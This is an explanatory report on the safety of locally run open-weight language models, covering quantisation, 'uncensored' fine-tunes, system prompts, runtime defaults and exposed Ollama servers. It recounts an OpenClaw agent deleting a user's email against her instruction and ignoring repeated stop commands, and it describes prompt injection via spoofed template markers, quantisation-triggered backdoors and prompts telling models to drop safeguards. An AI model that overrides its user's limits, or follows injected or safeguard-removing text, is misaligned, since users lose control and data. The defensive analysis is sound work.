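The models varied widely around the average. The corrected detector showed four of the eight refusing significantly less often at 4 bits and none refusing significantly more often. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate fell the most, by 18.5 points, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's changed by less than one point. Abbas and colleagues also cite a study by Prasad and Pal, who found that ordinary 4-bit quantisation made little difference to the safety of most models and that sampling temperature mattered more.

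If a home user tries one request on both the original model and a quantised copy and only one answers, that is very weak evidence that quantisation has damaged the model's refusals. Kaya found that 8-bit copies' replies were judged differently from the original's on 3% to 10% of individual prompts, even though the copies' overall rates of harmful replies did not change significantly.

These studies mostly concern accidental damage, but Kaya also cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that a malicious publisher can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantisation. Testing the full-precision file would not reveal this, so it matters who published the weights as well as who quantised them.

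### How common are deliberately altered versions?

Many publishers deliberately weaken models' refusals and say so. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or cards contained terms such as "uncensored". By September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, from 1,303 accounts. The repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total. According to an earlier version of the paper, more than half of them, 4,609, contained files in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses.

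The total is large, but Hugging Face had more than two million models at the time, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million downloads. Download counts may also exceed the number of users, because someone who runs a model on several machines may download it several times. The search terms also included "roleplay", "unsafe" and "jailbreak", so some of the 8,608 models may be ordinary ones for fiction or safety research. The figure is best read as a rough count of models that advertise something of this kind.

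To test whether the changes worked, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. An AI model judged the replies, and its verdicts matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of a sample of 300. The selection favoured recent and relatively large models, so the average altered model in the survey may comply less often. Some of the requests concerned breaches of Chinese regulations, which not everyone would call harmful.

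Altered models varied in how often they complied, from 35% to 96% of the requests in the earlier version of the paper, which used a less accurate judge. Someone who chooses a model because it is labeled "uncensored" may still get many refusals.

DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen with 14 billion weights, one of the unaltered models in that earlier test, complied with 41% of the requests, while Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4%. DeepSeek did not advertise its model as uncensored. The comparison doesn't prove that DeepSeek's training removed Alibaba's refusals, because DeepSeek may have started from a version of Qwen that had never learned them. In both cases, a user who saw two well-known names on the file and expected the safety training of either company would have been wrong.

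### Choosing a change and inheriting one

The people who download an uncensored model usually know what they are getting, and the survey is mostly about them. Their reasons vary, and little is known about those reasons because nobody can monitor a model that runs on a private computer. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), several people on X said they had used such models to make pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research an attack with explosives. These are anecdotes, and the second is an unverified boast, but these people seem to have known that the models lacked safeguards and wanted them for that reason.

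A person who installs Sushi-Coder for programming help gets no warning that it complies with more harmful requests than the Qwen model it came from. Its name describes a programming assistant, and its card has no safety note. Someone who picks a less safe GPTQ copy because it fits on their graphics card has not made a decision about safety either. Download counts for uncensored models do not show how many people are in this position, because these models are not labelled as uncensored.

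Some users may choose a modified model for its style without realising that it has also lost its refusals. A person who picks a role-play model for its prose may not know that it will also answer questions about weapons. Publishers also sometimes merge several models into one, and a person who downloads the result may not know that one of the original models was uncensored.

People who run a model that someone else has fine-tuned or compressed will find it hard to test at home whether its safety behavior has changed. Kaya used 400 jailbreak prompts to measure the 10-point change in Llama-3.2-3B, and the margin of error was still about 4 points either way. On 20 prompts, a 10-point change would mean only two different answers, which could easily be chance. A casual test can reveal a very large loss, such as the 68-point fall in the worst GPTQ copy, but it would probably miss the 13-point loss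 in Sushi-Coder.

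## Can a system prompt enforce a safety rule?

A system prompt can make a model more likely to follow a safety rule, but it can't enforce the rule. Enforcing it requires software that blocks the forbidden action regardless of what text the model produces. A system prompt takes a minute to write and needs no training data, and people can add one even if they can't tell whether the model's trained refusals still work.

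### Why a written rule influences a model without binding it

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as parts of the same text, and both affect the reply. The rule "Never give medical doses" makes the model less likely to give a dose, but a user who claims to be a nurse may make it more likely again. Unless someone has added a filter, nothing checks the finished reply against the rule.

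Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority over what the user writes, but some models have had no separate place for a system prompt. According to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, Google's Gemma models did not natively support a system role until Gemma 4. With earlier versions, software typically had to put the operator's rules in the user's turn.

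The markers that separate the system prompt from other text can also fail. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a model run commands and handle messages on a person's computer. *Prompt injection*, part of its documentation, describes how some locally run software treats a marker typed into an email or web page as a real one. A stranger's email could then include a passage that reaches the model as if it were a system prompt. OpenClaw removes the markers of several common model families from outside text before the model receives it. Hosted providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic clean the text themselves.

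### Safety prompts the user never sees

A model can receive a system prompt that its user didn't write. On 7 October 2025, five days after releasing the open-weight model Granite 4.0 H Small, IBM added a default system prompt to its chat template, with the instruction "Please ensure responses are professional, accurate, and safe". In an example on the model card (IBM, *granite-4.0-h-small*), the programmer's code sends only a question about IBM's laboratories, but the text that reaches the model begins with the safety instruction.

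The instruction is easy to lose because the template inserts it only when the system turn would otherwise be empty, according to a copy of the template's code on Hugging Face, *chat template.jinja*.

| What the application sends | System text the model receives |
|---|---|
| A user's message and nothing else | IBM's default, with the safety instruction |
| Its own system prompt | The application's prompt, without IBM's default |
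| Tools, but no system prompt | Instructions for calling the tools |
| Documents, but no system prompt | Instructions for answering from the documents |

A developer who writes "You are a weather assistant" therefore removes the safety instruction without deleting anything. Connecting a tool also removes it, even though the model can then do more damage. The loss may not matter much, but IBM's model card doesn't show how much the instruction helps, because it gives safety scores without comparing the model with and without it.

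IBM's documentation adds to the confusion. According to a December 2025 copy of *Prompt engineering*, a guide to the same family of models, the template "does not specify a default system prompt". A developer who read only the guide would think any caution caused by the hidden prompt came from the weights.

Changing the runtime can also remove a default prompt. The bare template that Ollama gives imported models, for example, has no place for one. Even a working chat template can lack the original's default. A commenter in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, posted a simplified template that includes a system prompt only if someone supplies one. People who install Granite 4 from Ollama's library get the template packaged there, so they would have to display it to see whether it includes IBM's instruction.

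Other hidden defaults are empty or have the opposite aim. The Hugging Face user yujiepan posted a copy of the template for Mistral Small 4, *mistral-small-4 / chat_template.jinja*, in which the default system prompt is blank. As of 2024, a template in text-generation-webui, a front-end for local models, described the assistant as giving "uncensored" responses whenever the user supplied no system prompt, according to a record of changes to the front-end's code, *Fix custom system messages in instruction templates*. Two people could run the same weights, write no system prompt, and get different behaviour because their software had given the model opposite instructions.

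### How much do safety prompts reduce harmful answers?

In an early test, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (*SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, 2023) wrote 100 requests that almost any model should refuse, on subjects such as suicide, fraud and child abuse. They sent each one to 11 open and 4 closed models, once with no system prompt and once with a short safety prompt that Mistral had published. Three trained annotators judged all 3,000 responses and agreed unanimously on 92% of them.

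The safety prompt reduced the share of unsafe responses from 25% to 16%. The share fell by 12 percentage points for the open models and 2.5 for the closed ones, which had much less room to improve. Individual models differed widely from these averages.

| Model | Unsafe without the safety prompt | Unsafe with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard-Mega (13B) | 50% | 15% |
| Mistral (7B) | 49% (46% in another passage of the paper) | 10% |
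| Zephyr-β (7B) | 36% | 17% |
| Cohere's Command | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly v2 (12B) | 69% | 73% |

Mistral's improvement is less surprising than the others because its developer wrote the prompt, and Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral. Dolly's improvement is small enough to be due to chance. Llama 2 was already safe on these requests without the prompt, while Dolly was still unsafe on nearly three quarters of them with it, so someone who knew only that both systems had a safety prompt would know very little about how safe either was.

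These results are now mainly of historical interest. Many of the open models had no safeguards of their own, and people made blunt requests without trying to get round the rule. Vidgen and colleagues didn't measure whether the prompt made models refuse harmless requests. But they also didn't try to find the best wording, and a better prompt might have done more.

More recent results are less encouraging. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured how often open-weight models with a web retrieval tool passed harmful requests to the tool, using 296 requests. It tested a safety prompt originally written for Llama 2, a sentence in the tool's description forbidding harmful use, and both together.

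| Model | No added rule | Safety prompt | Rule in the tool's description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48.6% | 43.9% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 67.2% | 82.4% | 56.1% | 70.9% |

The safety prompt made the smallest model worse by 15 points, which is too much to attribute to chance with this many requests. It isn't clear why, but one guess is that a small model gives more weight to the Llama 2 prompt's instruction to answer as helpfully as possible than to its warning. The rule in the tool's description lowered the rate for all three models, perhaps because it was specific to the action. Even in the best result in the table, the model let through more than a third of the harmful requests.

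These models date from 2024. Newer ones may follow instructions better, but their safety without a system prompt may also vary widely. *SafeTune* (2026) sent harmful prompts to four small models with no system prompt and collected 411 responses from each. Qwen3.5 0.8B gave harmful responses 46.7% of the time, Gemma 3 1B 29.2%, Llama 3.2 1B 5.6% and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B 2.9%. For someone running a small model at home, the choice of model could easily matter more than the wording of a safety prompt.

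### What security guidance recommends

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt should not "be used as a security control" or treated as a secret. Attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by sending messages and observing the replies, even if they never see the exact wording.

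One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose system prompt states a limit of $5,000 a day on transactions. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer who persuades the model to disregard it can move more money, however well the prompt is hidden. The payment system can prevent this by checking every transfer itself and rejecting any that exceed the limit. OWASP recommends that such checks be deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same decision, and that developers be able to audit them. It also recommends filtering harmful content outside the model, because training does not guarantee how a model will behave.

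OWASP published a new edition of its list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The entry on system prompts is now called "hidden context exposure" and covers anything the application gives the model that the user doesn't see. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose to third place as developers connected models to more tools.

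Nobody seems to have counted how many developers rely on a system prompt as their only safeguard. Vidgen and colleagues wrote that many developers used system prompts, filters and other guardrails to reduce unsafe responses, but gave no figure. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that some developers try to fix a model's faults by changing its prompts, but those developers may also have had other safeguards.

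### An agent that lost its instruction

The risk is greater when a model can act, because a person may not see a mistake until the model has already acted. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting her email anyway.

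The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and a screenshot on his blog. Yue wrote from her phone to ask what was happening, then told the agent three times in about two minutes to stop. It kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended its processes.

Yue said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software compresses the earlier part, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes. The compressed text no longer contained her instruction, so the model continued without it.

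This account depends on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and summaries of it differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue herself said that emails were deleted, so the deletion is less doubtful than the number. The agent software ran on her own computer, but the model it used may have been hosted remotely.

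Yue had reason to trust the arrangement. The same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so she had tested only whether the model would follow the instruction while it could read it, not whether the instruction would survive a longer session. Few people know more than Yue about how AI systems fail to do what people want, so expertise is not much protection against this mistake.

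She seems to have given the rule as an ordinary message. Software usually resends the system prompt with every request, so a rule placed there might have survived compaction. The model could still have failed to follow it.

When Yue later confronted the agent, it produced an apology and the assurance "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That assurance was more text in the conversation, so another compaction could remove it too.

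### Replacing a written rule with a permission

Ending the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model. Once the operating system stopped the program, nothing the model produced could have any effect. A permission works the same way but acts earlier, before the first email is sent.

OpenClaw's May 2026 security documentation calls rules in a system prompt "soft guidance only" and points users to controls in the software. A November 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes one of these controls, an approval system for commands. When the model proposes a command, the software checks it against the user's policy before running it. In "ask" mode, commands on an allowlist run immediately and any others wait for a person to approve them. If the software can't reach anyone for a required approval, it blocks the command by default. The software stores the policy in a database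 outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove it.

Commands on the user's own computer run without approval unless the user turns the approval system on. OpenClaw defends this default as a deliberate convenience for someone running their own assistant. The settings have also been easy to misread. In an undated earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec Tool* documentation, commands were set to run in a "sandbox", an isolated area where they can do little damage, but sandboxing itself was off, so they ran directly on the computer without approval. A user who saw the word "sandbox" in the settings could reasonably have believed that commands were isolated. This doesn't establish which settings Yue had.

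A permission also has to be narrow. The agent in Yue's screenshot used one command-line program to search her email and, apparently, to delete it. If a user puts the whole program on the allowed list to permit searches, that will permit deletions too. OpenClaw lets users restrict an entry to particular arguments, which could allow searches but not deletions. Giving the agent a login that can read email but not delete it would be a stronger safeguard, because the email service would reject the deletion.

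The difference between a prompted rule and a permission check matters more as an agent takes more actions. Suppose a model follows the rule "ask first" 99% of the time, independently for each action. Its chance of never breaking the rule over 200 actions is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A permission check that works correctly stops every forbidden action, however many the agent attempts.

Software can enforce only what it can recognise, however, and many safety rules concern the meaning of a reply.

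| Written rule | What software could do instead |
|---|---|
| Ask before deleting email | Hold the command for approval, or use a login that can't delete |
| Never transfer more than $5,000 a day | Have the payment system check the total |
| Don't reveal other customers' records | Give the model access only to the current customer's records |
| Don't give medical doses | Filter the replies, with some errors |
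| Be gentle with people in distress | Very little |

Approvals can fail too. A person who has approved fifty harmless commands may approve the next without reading it, and OpenClaw warns that an approved command can still change files. The operator can also turn off the approval system entirely, as with any other local safeguard.

### Where a system prompt is worth having

For the last rows of that table, a system prompt may be the best tool. The contractor who builds a homework helper could use one to state that its users are twelve years old. Safety training couldn't have supplied this fact, and a permission can't specify a tone suited to that age. A prompt is also easy to change when a teacher finds a problem, and anyone with access to it can read it, unlike a rule in the weights.

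Prompts work best against accidental harm. A pupil who asks a careless question isn't trying to defeat the rule, so making unsafe answers moderately less likely can be enough. In the 2023 tests, Wizard-Mega's rate of unsafe answers fell from 50% to 15%, a drop that would have protected many ordinary users, though a determined person could probably still have got an unsafe answer. The contractor should still test the prompt on the exact model the school will use, since a prompt that helps one model can make another worse.

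Strong models have also become harder to turn against their instructions. The September 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On that evidence, OpenClaw now counts the choice of model as a meaningful protection. But it cites success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to a particular defence, and warns that smaller models are much easier to steer. Those are the models that fit on most home computers. OpenClaw considers them usually fine for a chat-only personal assistant with no tools and only trusted input, but advises against them for an agent that can run commands or read a stranger's email.

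## What do runtimes and front-ends protect against by default?

The runtime and front-end around a local model determine whether it can run commands or receive messages from strangers. By default, the best-known programs put some limits on who can reach the model and which tools it can use, but any limits on its answers come from the weights. Ollama, llama.cpp, LM Studio and Open WebUI run without a content filter unless someone adds one.

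The table gives the defaults in the projects' recent documentation. The llama.cpp row describes llama-server, the project's program for answering requests over a network.

| Program | Content filter | Login | Who can connect | Tools | What it sends out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | None | None built in | Programs on the same computer | Left to the application | Prompts, if the user picks a cloud model |
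| llama.cpp | None | Optional key, off | Programs on the same computer | Built-in tools, off | Requests to download models |
| LM Studio | None | Optional token, off | Programs on the same computer | Asks before each call | Model searches and update checks, and prompts if the user pays for cloud features |
| Open WebUI | None until someone installs one | On | Often any device that can reach the port | Only administrators can create them | Prompts, if the user picks a hosted model |

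These programs appear to have no content filter, since their documentation describes none. Debian's *llama-server* manual page from August 2026 lists more than a hundred options, none of which checks prompts or replies for harmful content. Ollama's *FAQ* doesn't mention a content filter either.

A "filter" setting can also control access to models. An early version of Open WebUI's *Environment Variable Configuration* included ENABLE_MODEL_FILTER, which worked with a list of named models, such as llama3:instruct, to control which ones people could use. Turning it on would not have blocked harmful replies.

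### What a local address keeps out

By default, Ollama, llama-server and LM Studio listen only on 127.0.0.1, an address that a computer uses to reach itself, so connections from other devices fail before they reach the model. Changing the address to 0.0.0.0 makes the program listen on every network the computer is connected to. In Ollama this takes one setting, and the whole process takes under two minutes, according to Digital Citizen's *How to Expose Ollama to the Network on Windows*.

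This default is a strong safeguard against strangers because it works whatever text the model produces. It doesn't affect the model's output to the person at the keyboard or keep out other software on the same computer.

Any page open in a web browser can try to send a request to a local server, and the server's settings determine which websites may read the reply. By default, Ollama allows only pages that come from the computer itself, while llama-server allows every website unless someone turns on its built-in tools, which restricts access to local pages. The browser may still block such requests, but someone who believes that no website can reach a local llama-server with default settings is relying on the browser's protection and may be attributing it to the runtime.

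Flaws in the software can also let an attacker in. In August 2026, eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* reported that researchers had found ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, including two in llama-server with severity scores of 9.2 out of 10. Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, the security company's own account of the research, says several other products rely on the same core code. The researchers examined what an attacker could do with prompts, model files and the timing of requests. A malicious model file can reach the runtime even on a computer that accepts no outside connections, because the user downloads it.

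Most of this is ordinary software security. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 public security advisories that mention language models or related software, and found no new kind of programming weakness. The most common flaws let an attacker's input run as code. Failures to check who was making a request were more prominent in a sample of 100 advisories than in the full set.

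The projects' security policies suggest which problems their maintainers regard as their own. An older copy of llama.cpp's *Security Policy* warns against using llama-server on an untrusted network and states that none of the problems in its advice on secure use count as vulnerabilities in llama.cpp. In January 2026 a contributor narrowed the project's definition of a vulnerability further (ngxson, 2026, *security*). Open WebUI's *Security Policy* excludes harm caused by an administrator deliberately weakening the settings.

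These positions are reasonable, since a maintainer can't stop people from changing settings on their own computers. But they mean that someone who opens a server to the internet can't count on the project to treat any resulting problem as a bug and fix it.

### A login on the front-end doesn't protect the runtime

Of the four programs, only Open WebUI requires a login by default. It comes with email and password accounts, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3639*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the login was still on by default in 2026. Ollama has no login of its own, according to Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, which describes a rule for detecting outside connections. LM Studio users can require a token, a kind of password for programs, through an optional setting described in LM Studio's *Authentication*.

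Open WebUI's login has no effect on requests that go straight to Ollama. This matters little while Ollama accepts only local connections, but people often run the two programs in different places. Digital Citizen lists running Open WebUI on another machine as one reason to open Ollama to the network.

Something similar can happen on a single computer. Quor's *LM Studio*, a guide to connecting another application to LM Studio, is partly for people who run that application in a container, an isolated software environment. The container can't connect to LM Studio at its default address, so Quor tells these users to turn on LM Studio's "Serve on Local Network" setting or change the address to 0.0.0.0.

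Someone who installs a front-end with a login may therefore open up a runtime that has no login, to connect the two. The front-end's safeguards, including any content filter, then apply only to people who go through it.

Users can also open a port by accident when they run a model in a container. Ollama's FAQ includes a command for Docker, a popular program for running containers, that publishes Ollama's port without restricting it to the local computer. According to *Docker on a VPS* (2025), Docker bypasses UFW, a common Linux firewall. On a rented server with a public address, a port published this way is reachable from anywhere, even if UFW's rules block it. An owner who checks those rules could wrongly conclude that strangers can't connect.

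Documentation hosted by Mintlify includes a Docker command for Open WebUI that publishes the port in the same way. This is less serious because a stranger who finds the page still has to log in.

### What tools can do

The four programs put the permission check for tools in different places. With Ollama, it has to be in the application that runs them.

llama-server has experimental tools of its own, which can read, write and edit files and run commands. They are off by default, and Debian's manual page tells people not to enable them in untrusted environments. Once they are on, they run directly on the computer unless the user sets up a container for them. Since llama-server doesn't require a key by default either, a person who turns on every tool and opens the server to a network could let anyone on that network run commands on the computer.

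LM Studio shows a confirmation window before each tool call, where the user can read and edit what the model will send to the tool. If the user chooses to always allow a tool, the window stops appearing for it. Requests from other programs follow different rules. By default, a program can chat with the model without a token but needs one to use a tool plugin installed on the computer, which is riskier.

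In Open WebUI, tools can run any Python code with the same access as the server. Administrators can create tools, but other users need a permission that is off by default. According to Open WebUI's policy, granting that permission is equivalent to giving someone command-line access to the server.

According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45395* (2026), versions of the software before 0.9.5 checked this permission when a user created a tool but not when a user updated one. A user who had been denied the permission could therefore replace an existing tool's code and run it. An administrator who checked the settings would have seen nothing wrong.

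### Does local software keep data on the computer?

An older copy of Ollama's documentation said that Ollama doesn't send prompts and answers back to the company and that conversation data never leaves the user's machine. The current FAQ says this only about models that run locally. For cloud models, the company processes prompts on its servers but doesn't store them or train on them. Users can turn off all cloud features with a setting.

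Someone who learned the old answer and later picks a cloud model in the same program would hold an outdated belief, even though no one misled them and the program's name hasn't changed.

LM Studio (2026) makes a similar distinction in its privacy policy. Messages and documents stay on the device when the model runs there, while searches for new models and checks for updates go to the company. Prompts leave the device only if the user pays for cloud features and uses them. A copy of Open WebUI's *env.example*, a file of sample settings, has analytics switched off. But Open WebUI can list models from several providers in one menu, so a conversation's privacy may depend on which model the user selects.

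### Can a filter go between an open-weight model and its user?

An operator can put a filter between an open-weight model and its users. Meta released Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard and Code Shield so that developers could keep a model's outputs within a safety policy. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes these tools, but the same passage states that safety measures for open-weight models "cannot be deployed in between the model and the user".

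The claim is correct about the model's maker, who can publish a filter alongside the weights but can't force anyone to install it. It is also correct about a person who runs the weights alone and doesn't want a filter. It is wrong about the school with the homework helper, because the pupils can't remove a guard model that the contractor installs on the school's server.

Arnett and colleagues support their claim by saying that Meta integrated Llama Guard 3 into the release of Llama 3.1, and that others quickly undid this work. But the paper they cite is from 2023, a year before Llama 3.1 came out. Training a model to stop refusing also has no effect on a separate guard model, which still classifies whatever the altered model writes. Arnett and colleagues conclude that safety work on open models should start with filtering the training data. That is sensible advice for a maker, who can't control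 what happens after the download, but an operator can do more.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, is an early example of a model that people could run without its optional filter. The official software passed each finished picture to a separate filter meant to block sexual images. Other programmers wrote interfaces that loaded the same weights without the filter. Someone who had seen the official software block a picture could easily have thought the model itself had blocked it, and expected the same from any other interface.

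A company can enforce a filter on a customer's device if it controls the runtime as well as the weights. Apple's Foundation Models framework, introduced in 2025, lets apps use a language model that comes with the operating system. Apple's software checks the prompts and the replies, and the app gets an error if either fails the check. Developers can choose a more permissive mode for apps that rework text from the user, for example to summarise a news story about a violent crime. In that mode, requests for plain text don't cause those errors, but the model can still refuse.

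Microsoft's Windows AI features also screen prompts and replies. Developers can adjust how strict the screening is for categories such as violence and self-harm.

On both systems, developers can change only what the company allows, whereas an Ollama user can change everything. This enforcement covers only the company's own model, so a person who dislikes the filter on a Mac or Windows computer can install Ollama and run a different model.

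### 175,000 exposed servers

Ollama listens only locally by default, so nobody on the internet should be able to reach a copy with unchanged settings. Yet *Silent Brothers*, a study published in January 2026, found 175,108 reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. SentinelLABS, the research group of a security company, conducted the study with Censys, which scans the internet.

Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. The scan made 7.23 million observations, or about 25,000 a day, so it recorded at most that many hosts on an average day. It recorded 36% of the hosts only once. Another 13%, roughly 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

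The number of computers is also uncertain. Home internet addresses often change, so if the scan counted addresses, it could have counted one computer several times. But it may also have missed some servers. Ollama's FAQ explains how to make a server reachable through outside services such as ngrok, and a server opened this way appears at the service's address.

The exposed servers included both home and commercial machines. In one classification, 56% were on the networks of telephone and internet providers, which include home connections. In a broader one, 32% were on home and telecom networks, and another 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS couldn't classify between 16% and 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

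Over 48% of the hosts advertised that they could use tools. SentinelLABS treats these as systems connected to outside software, and considers the combination of tools, network exposure and weak authentication the most serious risk it found. The danger is probably smaller than this figure suggests. Ollama returns a tool call to whoever sent the request, so a stranger who prompts an exposed server receives the call on their own computer, where it can't affect the owner's files. The owner is at risk if an application that runs tools is also exposed, or if a stranger can influence what that application receives. The scan looked at Ollama rather than these applications, so we can't tell from it how often owners were at risk in this way.

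The same objection applies to private documents. SentinelLABS warns that a stranger could ask an exposed system to summarise a project plan or list the passwords in a company's code. That would work if the stranger reached the application that searches the documents, but a stranger who reached only the runtime would find a model that had never received those documents.

Four-bit formats made up 72% of the quantisations in the scan, but this is little evidence that the models' refusals had weakened. The most common format, Q4_K_M, was on 48% of the hosts, and it changed refusal rates very little in Kadadekar and Kaya's tests. The figures also don't show that the operators weighed up the options, since llama-server, for example, downloads Q4_K_M unless the user asks for something else. SentinelLABS itself is concerned that so many servers run the same few models in the same format that one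 flaw could affect a large share of them at once.

At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, had a standard system prompt telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher, because the scan could detect only prompts that servers exposed. Such a prompt may not work, since a model can fail to follow an instruction to drop its safeguards just as it can fail to follow a safety rule.

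People who write these prompts presumably know that the model would otherwise refuse, so they are poor examples of operators who overestimate their safeguards. But the operator may not have written the prompt. It could have come with a downloaded model. A stranger could also have added it, because anyone who can reach an exposed Ollama server can create models on it. For the same reason, operators may not have added all the models on the 1.46% of hosts that held 20 or more.

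Strangers can do harm on an exposed server even without tools. SentinelLABS points out that they can use it to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity, and that no company is watching for abuse. The model's trained refusals still apply, but many phishing messages look like ordinary business email, so a model may not refuse to write them. These uses are only possibilities, because the scan counted open servers and did not track what people did with them.

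### Did people open their servers by mistake?

Someone who believes a local program is secure because it is local could easily expose it to others. Suppose they install Ollama on a rented server and find that their laptop can't connect to it. They look up the problem, change the address to 0.0.0.0, and the laptop connects. They think of the model as their own private copy, so they have no reason to ask whether it has a login. Nothing on the screen shows that everyone else can now connect, and Ollama's FAQ explains how to change the address without mentioning that there is no login.

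At least one person has expressed something close to this belief. In a GitHub discussion titled *How Does Having An Account With OpenWebUI Improve Security as the FAQ Says?*, a user couldn't see why a program installed entirely on their own system needed an account, or how anyone outside could ever access it. They later explained that the sign-in page had made them think they needed an account on a website, so the page's wording was part of the problem. The login would have protected them whatever they believed, because it was on by default.

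One comment can't explain 175,108 hosts, and people can have good reasons to open a server. LM Studio's *Serve on Local Network* suggests using a powerful computer to run models for weaker devices, or letting several people share one copy. NVIDIA gives owners of its hardware a command that makes LM Studio listen at 0.0.0.0, so that other devices on the same trusted network can reach it. People who follow these instructions want to share the model with their household or office, not with the whole internet.

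SentinelLABS writes that exposing Ollama to the internet takes only one configuration change. This is true of a rented server with a public address, but a home router normally blocks outside connections, so the owner usually has to change a setting on the router too. Someone who has made both changes probably meant to reach the model from elsewhere, though they may still have assumed that strangers would need a password. Accidental exposure is more plausible on a rented server, particularly when Docker has opened the port.

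The roughly 23,000 servers that the scan saw most often may be services that their owners maintain deliberately, or they may be open by accident. An owner who doesn't know that a server is open has no reason to close it, so accidental exposure can last as long as deliberate exposure.

Researchers could learn more by warning the operators and asking them why their servers were open. The table lists what each explanation would predict.

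| Why the server is open | What the operator believes | Likely response to a warning |
|---|---|---|
| They share it with the public | Anyone can use it | Leave it open |
| They want to reach it from elsewhere | Strangers are unlikely to find it | Add a login or a private connection |
| Docker published the port | The firewall blocks outsiders | Close it |
| They opened it to another device | Outsiders can't reach a local model | Close it |

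If most operators closed their servers after a warning, that would be good evidence that they hadn't wanted them open to the public. But operators who had trusted a firewall would close them too, so to learn whether operators had confused "local" with "secure", researchers would have to ask what they had thought was keeping strangers out. A representative sample would be hard to reach because SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the hosts, and people who reply to a warning are probably more careful than those who ignore it.

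## How can documentation and design show where the safeguards are?

Nobody can tell by looking at a model file which safeguards the model has. People learn about them mostly from the model card, the download page and the model's name, which often leave out what a local user needs to know.

### What model makers disclose

Casper and colleagues reviewed what makers report about safeguards specific to open-weight models. They took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released language models in 2025, and picked each one's most downloaded model family as of 15 October. They searched the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of technique.

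| Technique | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from the training data | 6 of 10 |
| Testing what happens when someone tampers with the model | 1 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 of 10 |

Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences about the training data for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, while IBM wrote a whole section about the data for Granite 3.3. The documents for four model families, including DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, mentioned none of the five techniques.

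These counts show only the techniques that makers reported, and makers may have used others. Casper and colleagues also left out ordinary refusal training and content filters, because hosted models have those too. The counts therefore exclude the filter that DeepSeek describes in its DeepSeek-R1 paper and the guard models that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish. But the counted techniques that makers didn't report bear most directly on whether a safeguard lasts after someone changes the weights.

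Only the gpt-oss family has tampering tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training versions of the larger model to comply with unsafe requests and to do better at biology and hacking. From these tests, OpenAI concluded that a skilled attacker could not make the model dangerous enough to cross the company's threshold for high risk. The tests don't show how many refusals would remain after someone fine-tuned the model on recipes.

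In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined many more models in less detail. Of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 498 had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had what the researchers call safety-specific fields.

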